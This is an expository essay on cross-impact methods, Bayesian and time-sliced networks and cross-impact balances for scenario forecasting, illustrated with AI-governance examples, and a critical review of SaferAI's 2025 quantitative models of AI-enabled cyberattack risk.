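Enzer and Alter, two other early developers, argued that part of the confusion over cross-impact questions arose because the methods for collecting answers blurred correlation and causation. Their argument also suggests that some experts whose answers analysts judged incoherent may have had consistent opinions, because the experts answered a causal question and the analysts then applied Bayes' rule to their answers.

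The example of C, L and I shows that this could happen. Suppose an expert reads the network's arrows as causes, believes exactly what the network then implies, and takes every question to be about an intervention. The expert would fill in this matrix.

| If somebody made this happen | Initial probability | Probability of C | Probability of L | Probability of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, intense competition | 0.50 | – | 0.80 | 0.40 |
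| L, safety staff leave | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.25 |
| I, serious incident | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

Every entry is correct, but two of the three pairs fail the product rule. For competition and departures, the two ways of calculating the joint probability give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For competition and an incident, they give 0.20 and 0.125. An analyst who adjusted the entries to fix these failures would be changing correct answers. Departures and an incident pass, since both calculations give 0.125, but their true joint probability is 0.17, so it would still be misleading to read those entries as conditional probabilities.

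Causal answers have their own limits, which allow a stricter test. If A would have occurred anyway, imposing it changes nothing, so P(B|do(A)) can be no lower than P(A and B) and no higher than 1 − P(A and not B). Turoff's estimate of 0.20 falls within these limits if the probability that the study and the adaptation both occur is between 0.10 and 0.20. The earlier expert's answer also falls within them: a licensing law, with probability 0.5, would raise the probability of a postponed release from 0.2 to 0.5.

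The answer about the law meets this test but may still be implausible. When legislators pass the law without intervention, the probability of postponement can be at most 0.4. For the overall probability to reach 0.5, imposing the law when they would have rejected it would have to lead to postponement with a probability of at least 0.6. Developers would therefore have to respond more strongly to the law when legislators would have rejected it. An expert might have a reason to think so, but if the law and the postponement have no common cause and the postponement doesn't affect the law, then P(B|do(A)) = P(B|A) and the contradiction remains.

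Other recorded contradictions don't depend on the reading. The contradictory scores for printing costs in Roponen and Salo's 3D-printing study are impossible whether the experts learn about industry growth or a government causes it. The business students who judged height and weight also gave incoherent conditional probabilities, although the questions did not involve changing anyone's height.

Mitchell and Tydeman found that respondents often took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first." This is more relevant, but it does not show that the respondents were thinking of interventions. Someone who hears that staff left before any incident still has evidence of intense competition. The causal explanation therefore probably accounts for some incoherence, but these reports do not show how much. An analyst could find out by asking each expert how likely an incident is if news arrives that safety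 staff have left, and how likely it is if a court order removes them regardless of the state of competition. Answers near 0.34 and 0.25 would show that the expert distinguishes the two cases, and the analyst would know which number belongs in the matrix.

### Different arrows for the same probabilities

Nadkarni and Shenoy (2004) point out in *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks* that the arrows of a Bayesian network need not represent causes. Readers often assume that they do.

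In a network with only competition (C) and departures (L), an arrow from C to L needs P(C) = 0.5, P(L|C) = 0.8 and P(L|not C) = 0.2. An arrow from L to C needs P(L) = 0.5, P(C|L) = 0.8 and P(C|not L) = 0.2. Both networks give the same probability to all four scenarios. Data on how often competition and departures occur together therefore cannot favour either network, and neither can an expert's coherent judgments about those frequencies.

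With incidents added, three graphs fit the example's joint distribution equally well. In each, learning that nobody has left lowers the probability of an incident to 0.16. But if the arrows are read as causes, the graphs have different policy implications.

| Graph | Probability of an incident if somebody prevents departures | Probability of an incident if somebody prevents intense competition |
|---|---|---|
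| Competition causes both departures and incidents | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Departures cause competition, which causes incidents | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Incidents cause competition, which causes departures | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second graph might be right if staff who leave tend to found rival companies. Paying them to stay would then work as the naive reader of the matrix expected.

Probabilities do rule out some graphs. If departures and incidents were independent causes of competition, with an arrow from each to C, then news of departures alone would leave the probability of an incident at 0.25, but in the example it is 0.34. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs express the same conditional independences exactly when they link the same pairs of factors, ignoring direction, and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked parents meet at a factor. Probabilities can therefore identify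 only the directions of the arrows at these meeting places and any directions that follow from them. The analyst has to get the other directions from sources such as experiments, the order of events in time or experts' knowledge of how things work.

Roponen and Salo's method depends on this kind of outside knowledge. They advise analysts to order the factors so that none affects an earlier one, and the arrows in the fitted network are causal only to the extent that this ordering matches the direction of influence.

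### What a causal network assumes

A Bayesian network can predict the effects of interventions only if its arrows stand for direct causes among the factors in the model and the model includes every common cause of two or more of those factors. If the model left out competition, which causes both departures and incidents, the best-fitting network would need an arrow between those two factors, and that arrow would be false as a causal claim whichever way it pointed.

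A less obvious assumption is that an intervention changes only the table of the factor it targets. Suppose a government stops departures by banning safety staff from changing jobs. Resentful staff might work less carefully, which would raise the probability of an incident at every level of competition. Retaining them with generous pay might not have this effect. If so, "preventing departures" is too vague to be given a single probability of an incident, and the analyst should ask the experts about each policy separately.

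One solution is to add the policy as a factor, with arrows to departures and anything else it affects. The source events in Turoff and Bañuls's model have a similar role, since nothing in the model influences them and the user sets each one to match the organisation in question. If nothing outside the model drives both the policy and another factor, learning that the policy exists and imposing it lead to the same probability. A cross-impact matrix can include a row for the policy too. But governments tend to act when they are worried, so news of a retention scheme may be evidence of intense competition. The question to the experts should therefore specify that the government would adopt the scheme regardless of how competitive the industry was.

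### Combining experts who draw different graphs

An expert's first account of causes usually leaves some out. Nadkarni and Shenoy start from causal maps, which are diagrams of the causes and effects an expert describes in an interview. An arrow in the map means that the expert sees a connection, but a missing arrow may mean only that the expert did not mention one. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow represents a conditional independence, so the analyst has to check the missing arrows with the expert.

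Nadkarni and Shenoy illustrate the check with the buyer of a used car. In the map from the first interview, mileage and the car's history had no effect on its performance. After seeing that map, the buyer added arrows from both to performance, and another from brand to price. Their main case, a decision about outsourcing an online ticketing application, uses the map of a single systems analyst. The procedure makes one person's graph fit to use as a Bayesian network. Each graph in a group should go through it before the graphs are merged, because otherwise, when somebody forgets an arrow, the omission counts as a vote against that arrow.

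Taking a majority vote on each arrow can produce a graph that no expert would accept. Suppose one expert draws arrows from C to L and from L to I, a second draws arrows from L to I and from I to C, and a third draws arrows from I to C and from C to L. None of their graphs contains a loop, but each arrow has two votes out of three, so the majority graph includes all three arrows. Together they form a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain.

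A stricter voting rule can prevent this. Each expert can draw at most two of the three arrows in such a loop, so a loop of three cannot form if every arrow needs more than two thirds of the votes. With ten factors, a loop could pass through all of them. Excluding it for certain means requiring more than 90% of the votes for each arrow, and few arrows would get that many. Agreeing on the order of the factors first is usually better, because arrows that all point forward cannot form a loop. The tuberculosis researchers used a looser version of this method when they sorted their factors into four stages.

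Averaging the experts' probabilities and ignoring their graphs can also make independent events look dependent. Suppose two experts agree that departures (L) and an incident (I) are independent. The first gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.1. Their joint probabilities are 0.32 and 0.02, which average 0.17. The average probabilities of departures and of an incident are 0.5 and 0.25. The combined distribution therefore has P(I|L) = 0.17/0.5 = 0.34 rather than 0.25, exactly as if intense competition drove both. This dependence arises only because the experts disagree about how likely the two events are.

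*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) considers settling the causal graph first and then combining probabilities within it. In this example, the group would agree to leave out the arrow and average only the two marginal probabilities, so P(I|L) would stay at 0.25.

Experts who cannot agree on a graph can still help a policymaker if the analyst calculates the effect of each policy under each expert's graph. Preventing intense competition lowers the probability of an incident to 0.10 in two of the three graphs in the table above, while paying staff to stay helps only if departures cause competition. The experts could then concentrate on the arrow from departures to competition, for instance by counting the rival companies that former safety staff have founded.

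## Feedback loops and the order of events

Two rival states, A and B, have safety rules for AI developers. Each is more likely to relax its rules if the other does, because it does not want its companies to fall behind. A cross-impact matrix has one cell for A's influence on B and another for B's influence on A. A Bayesian network would need an arrow in each direction, which would form a loop.

Bayesian networks ban loops because the scenario probabilities calculated from a network with a loop may not total 1. Suppose each of two states, A and B, relaxes its rules with probability 0.6 if the other does and 0.3 if the other does not. With arrows in both directions, multiplying the table entries gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both relaxing, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A alone, 0.12 for B alone, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for neither, for a total of 1.09.

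### Drawing events in random order

Early cross-impact methods handled mutual influence by simulation. In Gordon's Monte Carlo procedure, as Panula-Ontto describes it, a program takes the events in random order and decides by a random draw whether each one occurs. After each draw, it adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. The program repeats this process many times, as AXIOM does, and an event's final probability is the share of runs in which it occurs.

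Suppose experts give each state an initial probability of 0.3 and say that this would rise to 0.6 if the other state relaxed its rules. The simplest version of the procedure changes a probability only when an event occurs, as the cards in the game *Future* did. Whichever state comes first in the order then relaxes with probability 0.3, and the other relaxes with probability

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

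Each state comes first in half the runs, so its final probability is (0.3 + 0.39)/2 = 0.345 rather than the experts' 0.3. The gap is too large to be chance, since the random error over 10,000 runs is only about 0.005. Both states relax in 18% of runs, so the probability that one relaxes given that the other does is 0.18/0.345 = 0.52, which doesn't match the original 0.6 either.

The drift arises because a decision to relax raises the other state's probability, while a decision to keep the rules does nothing to lower it. For the average to stay at 0.3, the probability after the other state keeps its rules has to be

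(0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6)/0.7 = 0.171.

Gordon uses this calculation for events that do not occur. With it, the state that comes second relaxes with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.171 = 0.3, and the drift disappears.

The order of the two states then makes no difference. The simulation has the same joint distribution as a Bayesian network with a single arrow between A and B, in either direction. A matrix with conditional probabilities in both directions therefore does not necessarily describe a feedback loop.

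With a third rival state, the results again drift somewhat from the experts' estimates. After each draw, Gordon's procedure multiplies the odds that another state relaxes its rules by 3.5 if the drawn state relaxed its own and by 0.48 if it kept them. If all three pairs have the same numbers, each state's final probability is 0.302, close to the initial 0.3, but the probability that one state relaxes given that a particular rival does is 0.64 instead of 0.6. The experts' 0.6 already included the effect of the third state's reaction, and the simulation adds that effect again.

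Drift can also distort the apparent effect of a policy. Gordon changes the matrix to reflect the policy and compares the results with an earlier "calibration run". Suppose a policy cuts A's initial probability to 0.2 and changes nothing else. In the simplest version of the procedure, A's final probability falls from 0.345 to 0.26. An analyst who compared 0.26 with the experts' original 0.3 would see a fall of 0.04 instead of 0.085.

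### Whether an initial probability includes the other state's influence

The correction to 0.171 is right only if the experts' 0.3 is a marginal probability, which already allows for the chance that the other state relaxes. If they meant the probability that A relaxes given that B keeps its rules, 0.3 needs no correction.

Panula-Ontto explains that if the experts judged each event in isolation, the change from initial to final probability shows the influence of the other events. Gordon thinks that if they gave marginal probabilities, a large change may partly reflect inconsistent estimates. But the procedure alone can also cause the change, as in the AXIOM example, where 0.3 and 0.6 are coherent.

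Asking the experts how likely A is to relax its rules if B keeps them would show whether their original 0.3 was a marginal probability. An answer near 0.17 means that it was, and an answer of 0.3 means that it was not. In Godet's SMIC method, experts estimate, for every pair of events, the probability of each event if the other does not occur.

Even if the experts give a probability of 0.3, the analyst still has to know whether a state can reverse its decision. In the random-order simulation, each state decides only once. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the first state keeps its rules and the second then relaxes its own, but the first cannot respond.

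Suppose instead that each state independently has a 0.3 probability of relaxing its rules whatever its rival does, 0.3 of relaxing them only if its rival does, and 0.4 of never relaxing them. These figures fit the experts' answers. A then relaxes with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. If the states can also restore their rules and keep reacting to each other indefinitely, the long-run probability p that a state's rules are relaxed satisfies p = 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.43.

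| Interpretation of 0.3 and 0.6 | Probability that A relaxes | Probability that both relax |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.3 already includes the other state's influence | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The 0.3 excludes it, and each state decides once, in random order | 0.345 | 0.18 |
| The 0.3 excludes it, and a state can relax later in response | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| The 0.3 excludes it, and both states keep revising their rules | 0.43 | 0.26 |

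The last row is an example of a dependency network, which Heckerman and colleagues introduced in 2000. Its graph may contain loops, and each factor has a table of probabilities given its parents' outcomes. A program starts with arbitrary outcomes and repeatedly redraws each factor's outcome from its table, using the current outcomes of its parents. After many rounds, the frequencies of the scenarios stabilize.

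In this example the result agrees with both states' tables, but a dependency network also accepts tables that contradict each other. Suppose A still reacts to B, while B's table gives a 0.3 probability of relaxing whatever A does. No joint distribution fits both tables, because if B's relaxation makes A's more likely, learning that A has relaxed must raise the probability that B has. The program still produces an answer, but the answer depends on when it records the scenario. The probability that both states have relaxed is 0.18 just after it redraws A, and 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.117 just after it redraws B. Heckerman and colleagues intended the method mainly for tables learned from large data sets, which nearly agree because they come from the same data, whereas experts' answers have no shared data to keep them consistent.

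### A copy of each factor for each year

A dynamic, or time-sliced, Bayesian network can represent feedback because it contains a separate copy of each factor for each period. One arrow runs from A in year one to B in year two, and another from B in year one to A in year two. Both point forward in time, so they do not form a loop. An arrow also connects each state's year-one copy to its year-two copy, because its earlier decision affects its later position.

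Suppose that both states start with their rules in place and that relaxing them is irreversible. Each year, a state that still has its rules relaxes them with probability 0.1, or 0.3 if the other state had relaxed its rules by the end of the previous year.

| Position after year one | Probability | Probability that both have relaxed after year two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has relaxed | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
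| Only one has relaxed | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.0540 |
| Both have relaxed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 |

The products add up to 0.072. If the states did not influence each other, each would have a 0.19 probability of relaxing by the end of year two, and the probability that both relax would be 0.19² = 0.036. Influence therefore doubles the probability that both relax, but raises the probability for a single state only from 0.19 to 0.208. By the end of year five, the probability that both have relaxed is 0.36 with influence and 0.17 without it.

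This model needs only two judgments for each state, because the yearly probabilities stay the same. Suppose a larger model has ten yes-or-no factors, each depending on its own previous outcome and those of three others. Each factor's table then has 2⁴ = 16 lines, so the experts must supply 160 probabilities for the step from one year to the next, plus ten for the first year if the factors start independent. If they expect the relationships to change every year, a five-year model needs 10 + 4 × 160 = 650 probabilities, about ten times the 63 of an ordinary network with up to three parents per factor.

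The analyst also has to choose the length of a period. With yearly periods, B cannot respond to A until the following year. If the analyst uses half-years, and converts the yearly probabilities so that 0.1 and 0.3 remain correct over a full year, the probability that both have relaxed after two years rises from 0.072 to 0.089. As the periods get shorter, it approaches 0.104. So the experts need to estimate how quickly, as well as how strongly, one state could respond to the other.

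Roponen and Salo's method allows a more compact model, because a factor's outcomes can be the times at which an event might happen. Each state could be a single factor with the outcomes "year one", "year two" and "later or never". But some of the judgments then become awkward. In the example, the probability that B relaxed in year one is 0.1 when nothing is known about A, but 0.25 if A relaxed in year two. To arrive at 0.25, an expert has to reason back from A's decision to what may have prompted it.

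Most widely used cross-impact methods cannot easily represent time, according to Panula-Ontto. One exception is KSIM, which Kane published in 1972. It projects how quantities rise and fall between a minimum and a maximum, with their influences on one another fixed for the whole period. It does not give the probability of an event.

### Cross-impact balances

In 2006, Weimer-Jehle introduced Cross-Impact Balances (CIB), the scoring method that Ross and Ross used with their simulated panel. A score is positive if one outcome promotes another and negative if it restricts the other. The method identifies scenarios in which the outcomes support one another, and it doesn't use probabilities.

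*Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) quotes Weimer-Jehle's reason for avoiding conditional probabilities. To estimate one, experts must know which influences exist and also work out what the whole network of influences will produce. In the example of three rival states, the 0.6 had to include the third state's reaction. In CIB, experts judge only direct influence. They imagine that they know a single fact, for instance that B has relaxed its rules, and judge whether its direct influence is a hint that A will or will not do the same.

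In the matrix below, the third factor is an international agreement on AI safety rules. Each row shows how one outcome influences the others. The scores are invented.

| Outcome | A keeps | A relaxes | B keeps | B relaxes | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A relaxes its rules | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| B keeps its rules | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
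| B relaxes its rules | −2 | +2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Agreement in force | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| No agreement | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores in the rows of its three outcomes. Suppose both states keep their rules under an agreement. "A keeps" receives +1 from B and +2 from the agreement, a total of 3, while "A relaxes" receives −3. The totals for B are the same. The agreement receives +1 from each state, a total of 2, while "no agreement" receives −2. The scenario is consistent because each of its outcomes has a higher total than the alternative.

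The scenario in which both states relax their rules and there is no agreement is also consistent. The other six are inconsistent. For example, if A relaxes its rules while B keeps its own and there is no agreement, "B keeps" scores −2 − 1 = −3 and "B relaxes" scores +3, so B's outcome is not the one with the higher score. The test can handle mutual influence because it applies to a complete scenario and does not depend on the order of events.

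The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an application to ten global systems, each with three to five possible states, which gives between 59,049 and about 9.8 million combinations. A program checks every combination to find those whose states support each other, which the institute interprets as possible stable futures.

Stankov and colleagues, who used CIB to study urban health in Latin America with eleven factors, found that answering many of its questions could be mentally taxing. They were also concerned that an expert who had scored the effect of high car use might reverse the sign for low car use. In the matrix above, reversing signs would miss that a rival's decision to relax has a stronger effect than its decision to keep the rules. The researchers therefore let experts choose from a set of graphs of different relationships, so that one choice covered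 both levels of the influencing factor. Their article describes this questionnaire but does not compare its results with those from the standard question.

### Why consistent scenarios can be unsafe for risk assessment

Salo and colleagues argue that CIB is a poor basis for assessing risk because it concentrates on so few scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, only three of 324 scenarios are consistent. Analysts who study only the consistent scenarios may miss much of the risk from the others and wrongly declare a dangerous system safe, which can be a far worse mistake than taking an unnecessary precaution.

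The time-sliced model of A and B supports this argument, since in it a scenario can fail the consistency test and still be likely. After two years, the probability that exactly one state has relaxed is 0.27, nearly four times the probability that both have. Once one state has relaxed, the other takes a little over three years on average to follow. A period with one set of rules relaxed could be dangerous, but in the CIB matrix every scenario with one relaxed state and one strict one is inconsistent.

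Salo and colleagues also construct matrices that have no consistent scenario. They say that contradictory scores could explain this, but a feedback loop can also cause it. Suppose intense competition between developers makes a serious incident likely, and an incident reduces competition. Lower competition makes further incidents less likely, and competition eventually returns. No combination of high or low competition with an incident or no incident is stable, so CIB finds no consistent scenario, although one or more serious incidents may happen during this cycle. A time-sliced network could give the probability of an incident in each year.

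Salo and colleagues concede that non-probabilistic methods need not lead to unsafe conclusions, because analysts can deliberately add dangerous scenarios and allow for the effects of scenarios they have not worked out in detail. They object that these methods have no theory for deciding whether such adjustments are sufficient. For non-probabilistic work, they prefer methods that select a set of scenarios for diversity as well as consistency. That seems a sensible use for CIB too. It can show which combinations would tend to persist, provided nobody treats the rest as negligible.

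### The dispute over using probabilities at all

Some researchers object more generally to using probabilities for the future. In *The siren call of probability*, Derbyshire (2017) argues that probabilities based on observed frequencies have well-known drawbacks for thinking about the future, and that subjective probabilities have similar problems. Derbyshire distinguishes risk from a deeper uncertainty and proposes criteria for when probability is appropriate.

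Roponen and Salo list seven of Derbyshire's concerns: determinism, openness, additivity, nonstationarity, crucial decisions, accurate aggregation and innate subjectivity. They claim that their method addresses the first three "to some extent".

On determinism, Roponen and Salo reply that an outcome can belong to many scenarios with different probabilities, so no single scenario has to represent it. The objection about openness is that analysts must list every possible outcome before assigning probabilities. Roponen and Salo accept that their method requires this, but say that estimating a probability for each outcome helps experts check that the list is complete, and that analysts can later add factors or divide outcomes into more specific ones. They give the same reply on additivity, because earlier probability judgments remain valid when scenarios become more detailed.

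The reply on openness is only partly convincing. If an analyst divides "A relaxes its rules" into relaxing them for all developers and only for military projects, the original 0.3 still holds as the total for both. But suppose A and B unexpectedly merge their AI programmes under a joint agency with its own rules. If neither "keeps" nor "relaxes" describes this, the experts have to lower the existing probabilities to make room for a new outcome. Checking that the old probabilities sum to 1 would not have revealed the omission, because the experts had divided all the probability between the outcomes they were offered.

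Roponen and Salo say that better computation cannot readily resolve the other four concerns, though careful elicitation arguably can. This is less plausible for nonstationarity, where the relationships in the model change over time. If experts expect the yearly probability of 0.1 to change, careful elicitation may reveal this, and a time-sliced network can then use different values for different years. But elicitation cannot reveal a change that no expert expects.

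In 2026, Derbyshire, Beard and other editors of the journal *Futures* raised related concerns in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*. They argue that models represent what people already know and so are poor at anticipating surprises. They add that most models need stable relationships, whereas the policies that models help to justify are meant to change the world. If A's government read a forecast that both states would probably relax their rules, it might relax its own first to gain an advantage, or propose a treaty to prevent the race. Either response could make the original probabilities wrong.

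The editors are mainly concerned with models that use large amounts of quantitative data, and they want researchers to combine modelling with other methods, not abandon it. Several of their criticisms also apply to CIB, which requires analysts to list outcomes in advance and scores relationships that may change. Dropping the probabilities removes the false precision of a figure such as 0.072 but does not help analysts think of outcomes they have missed.

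Cambridge Econometrics' *The tyranny of the present and how to avoid it* objects to relying only on probabilities and recommends imagining what might happen, then making preparations that seem fitting and affordable. Imagination can add outcomes to consider, but deciding which preparations are worth their cost is harder without some idea of likelihood. A government that weighs costs against expected losses and spends $10 million to avert a $1 billion loss is assuming that the money lowers the probability of that loss by at least one percentage point. If its experts cannot justify a single number, it could state this assumption as a range, as Salo and colleagues do with their risk bounds.

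## SaferAI's Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published three papers on modelling the risks of advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares how nuclear power, aviation and other industries model risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a method based on Bayesian networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

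Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, target and attack. They range from amateurs who redirect company payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly economic damage if attackers do not use AI, and if they have unrestricted use of an AI system with a given level of ability.

### From a test score to yearly damage

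The expected damage in a year is the product of four quantities:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is then $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by 20%, the expected damage would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07.

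The root of the graph is the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The root's possible outcomes are levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the system can solve. Each quantity that depends on AI has an arrow from one of the two benchmarks, and experts estimate that quantity at every level of ability.

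These arrows represent evidence rather than causation. A high score is evidence of an ability that would also help attackers, but a developer could raise a system's score by training it on the test tasks without making attacks any more damaging.

The root also simplifies a system's abilities by treating it as able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of was five solved tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their difficulty ranking of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. This gave the first 14 tasks, since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. The network therefore treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the system solved only two of them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure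 is imperfect.

### Steps that must all succeed

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into steps. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' aims into 14 categories. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does.

If an attack has six steps and each may depend on all the earlier ones, a complete set of conditional probability tables contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities. But the probability that all six steps succeed depends on only one row of each table, the row where every earlier step succeeded. Experts therefore need to supply only six numbers for each level of AI ability.

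Some steps have parts. If all the parts are necessary, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate applies, which for two parts A and B is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, this gives 0.7. The formula assumes that A and B are independent. The probability could be as low as 0.5 if the same defences tend to stop both options, or as high as 0.9 if each option tends to work where the other fails. A third gate, CHOICE, covers cases in which the attacker can try only one of the options.

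In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set the leak terms of these gates to zero, which leaves out any route to success that the model does not list. They acknowledge that the term is important but say they dropped it for simplicity. Dropping it can only lower the estimated probability of success. Their general formula for the AND gate is also wrong as printed, because it gives a probability of 1 when none of the necessary parts has occurred. Their formula for a complete sequence of steps correctly uses the plain product.

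### What the experts supplied

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group extorts money from a small or medium-sized company. The scenario has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with an online discussion in between. For every estimate, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values, for a total of 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons.

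The researchers had already reduced the work by leaving out any probability that was at least 85% without AI. They also linked each quantity to a single benchmark. If every quantity had depended on both benchmarks, the experts would have faced 25 combinations of levels and 250 estimates per round. As a result of this choice, some quantities depend on a benchmark that has little connection to them. Many experts found it hard to say how an AI system's success at technical tasks would affect the chance that a victim pays, and their estimates for that step were among the most divided.

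An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to report a wide range. For each of the nine experts, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the estimates from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have taken little account of how unusual their views were. One estimate was a third of the value without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value. Another expert gave the same answer for a quantity at all five levels.

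The estimates without AI come from incident reports, case studies and other published data, and one specialist reviewed each scenario. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer questioned all three. Murray and colleagues had raised one of them from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The test shows that a reviewer can notice large errors, but it had only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The paper reports no comments on the nine genuine probabilities, so it does not show how often the reviewer would have questioned those too.

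### Sampling one expert at a time

A program combines the experts' answers by simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from distributions that match that expert's ranges, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times.

Using one expert at a time affects the program's estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9, and another gives each of them 0.3. The attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53 according to the first and 0.3⁶ = 0.0007 according to the second, which average 0.27. If the program instead chose an expert afresh for every step, the average for each step would be 0.6, and the attack would succeed with probability 0.6⁶ = 0.05. The second method would ignore that an expert who expects attackers to do well at one step tends to expect the same at the others.

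The same problem remains within each expert's answers. If AI turns out to be more useful to attackers than an expert expected, that expert's estimates for all the steps would probably be too low. But once the program has chosen an expert, it draws a value for each step independently. This can make both the estimated average damage and the uncertainty about it too small.

### Language models as estimators

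For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the nine experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five profiles of imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked for only one round of estimates, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the scenario that the human experts had covered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

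These differences multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³ = 0.027, or about 1/37, of the human figure. Lowering each of six step probabilities by just 6% would lower the probability of success by 31%. Murray and colleagues report that the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Close agreement on individual probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on total risk.

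The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though the prompt said that this system could do everything the less capable one could. The paper suggests that the model may have given too much weight to how closely the hardest task resembled the step in question, or that the paper's ranking of the tasks may be wrong.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that the language model's estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the team used one benchmark instead of the other to describe the same AI system's ability. They conclude that the model is internally consistent, but its estimates could still be consistently wrong.

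### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Systems able to solve even the hardest tasks would raise the damage further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

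SaferAI measured each quantity's share of the increase with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Because the model multiplies the quantities together, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the probability of success, their shares would be one third and two thirds.

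In the two remaining scenarios, extortion of large companies and espionage by a state, expected damage fell. The language model's reasons mentioned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also point to an effect of its narrow ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculate the mean from the ends of the fitted distribution, a and b, and its most likely value, m:

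mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose that, without AI, the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the distribution runs from 5 to 100, with a mean of about 24. If the language model's estimate with AI has a most likely value of 15 but a range of only 12 to 20, the mean falls to about 15. The expected damage then falls even though the most likely number of attackers has risen. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful, and the same effect may have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios.

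The results for "state of the art" AI are also out of date. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a set of 37 in 2025. They had no BountyBench scores for the newest systems, so they probably set the level too low even at the time. AI systems have become considerably better at these tasks since then. A user can move the root of the network to a higher level without asking the experts again, but only up to the hardest task. Beyond that, the network gives the same risk even if a system becomes more capable.

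Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for showing the direction of a change or for deciding which risks to prioritize.

### Whether each step depends only on the one before

Let s₁, s₂ and so on stand for success in each step. By the chain rule, the probability that all of them succeed is

P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × P(s₃|s₁, s₂) × …

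Murray and colleagues say that experts need to consider only the previous step, so the third term becomes P(s₃|s₂). They reason that the whole attack fails if any step fails. This is a good reason to ignore the table rows where an earlier step failed, but not to drop the condition that the earlier steps succeeded.

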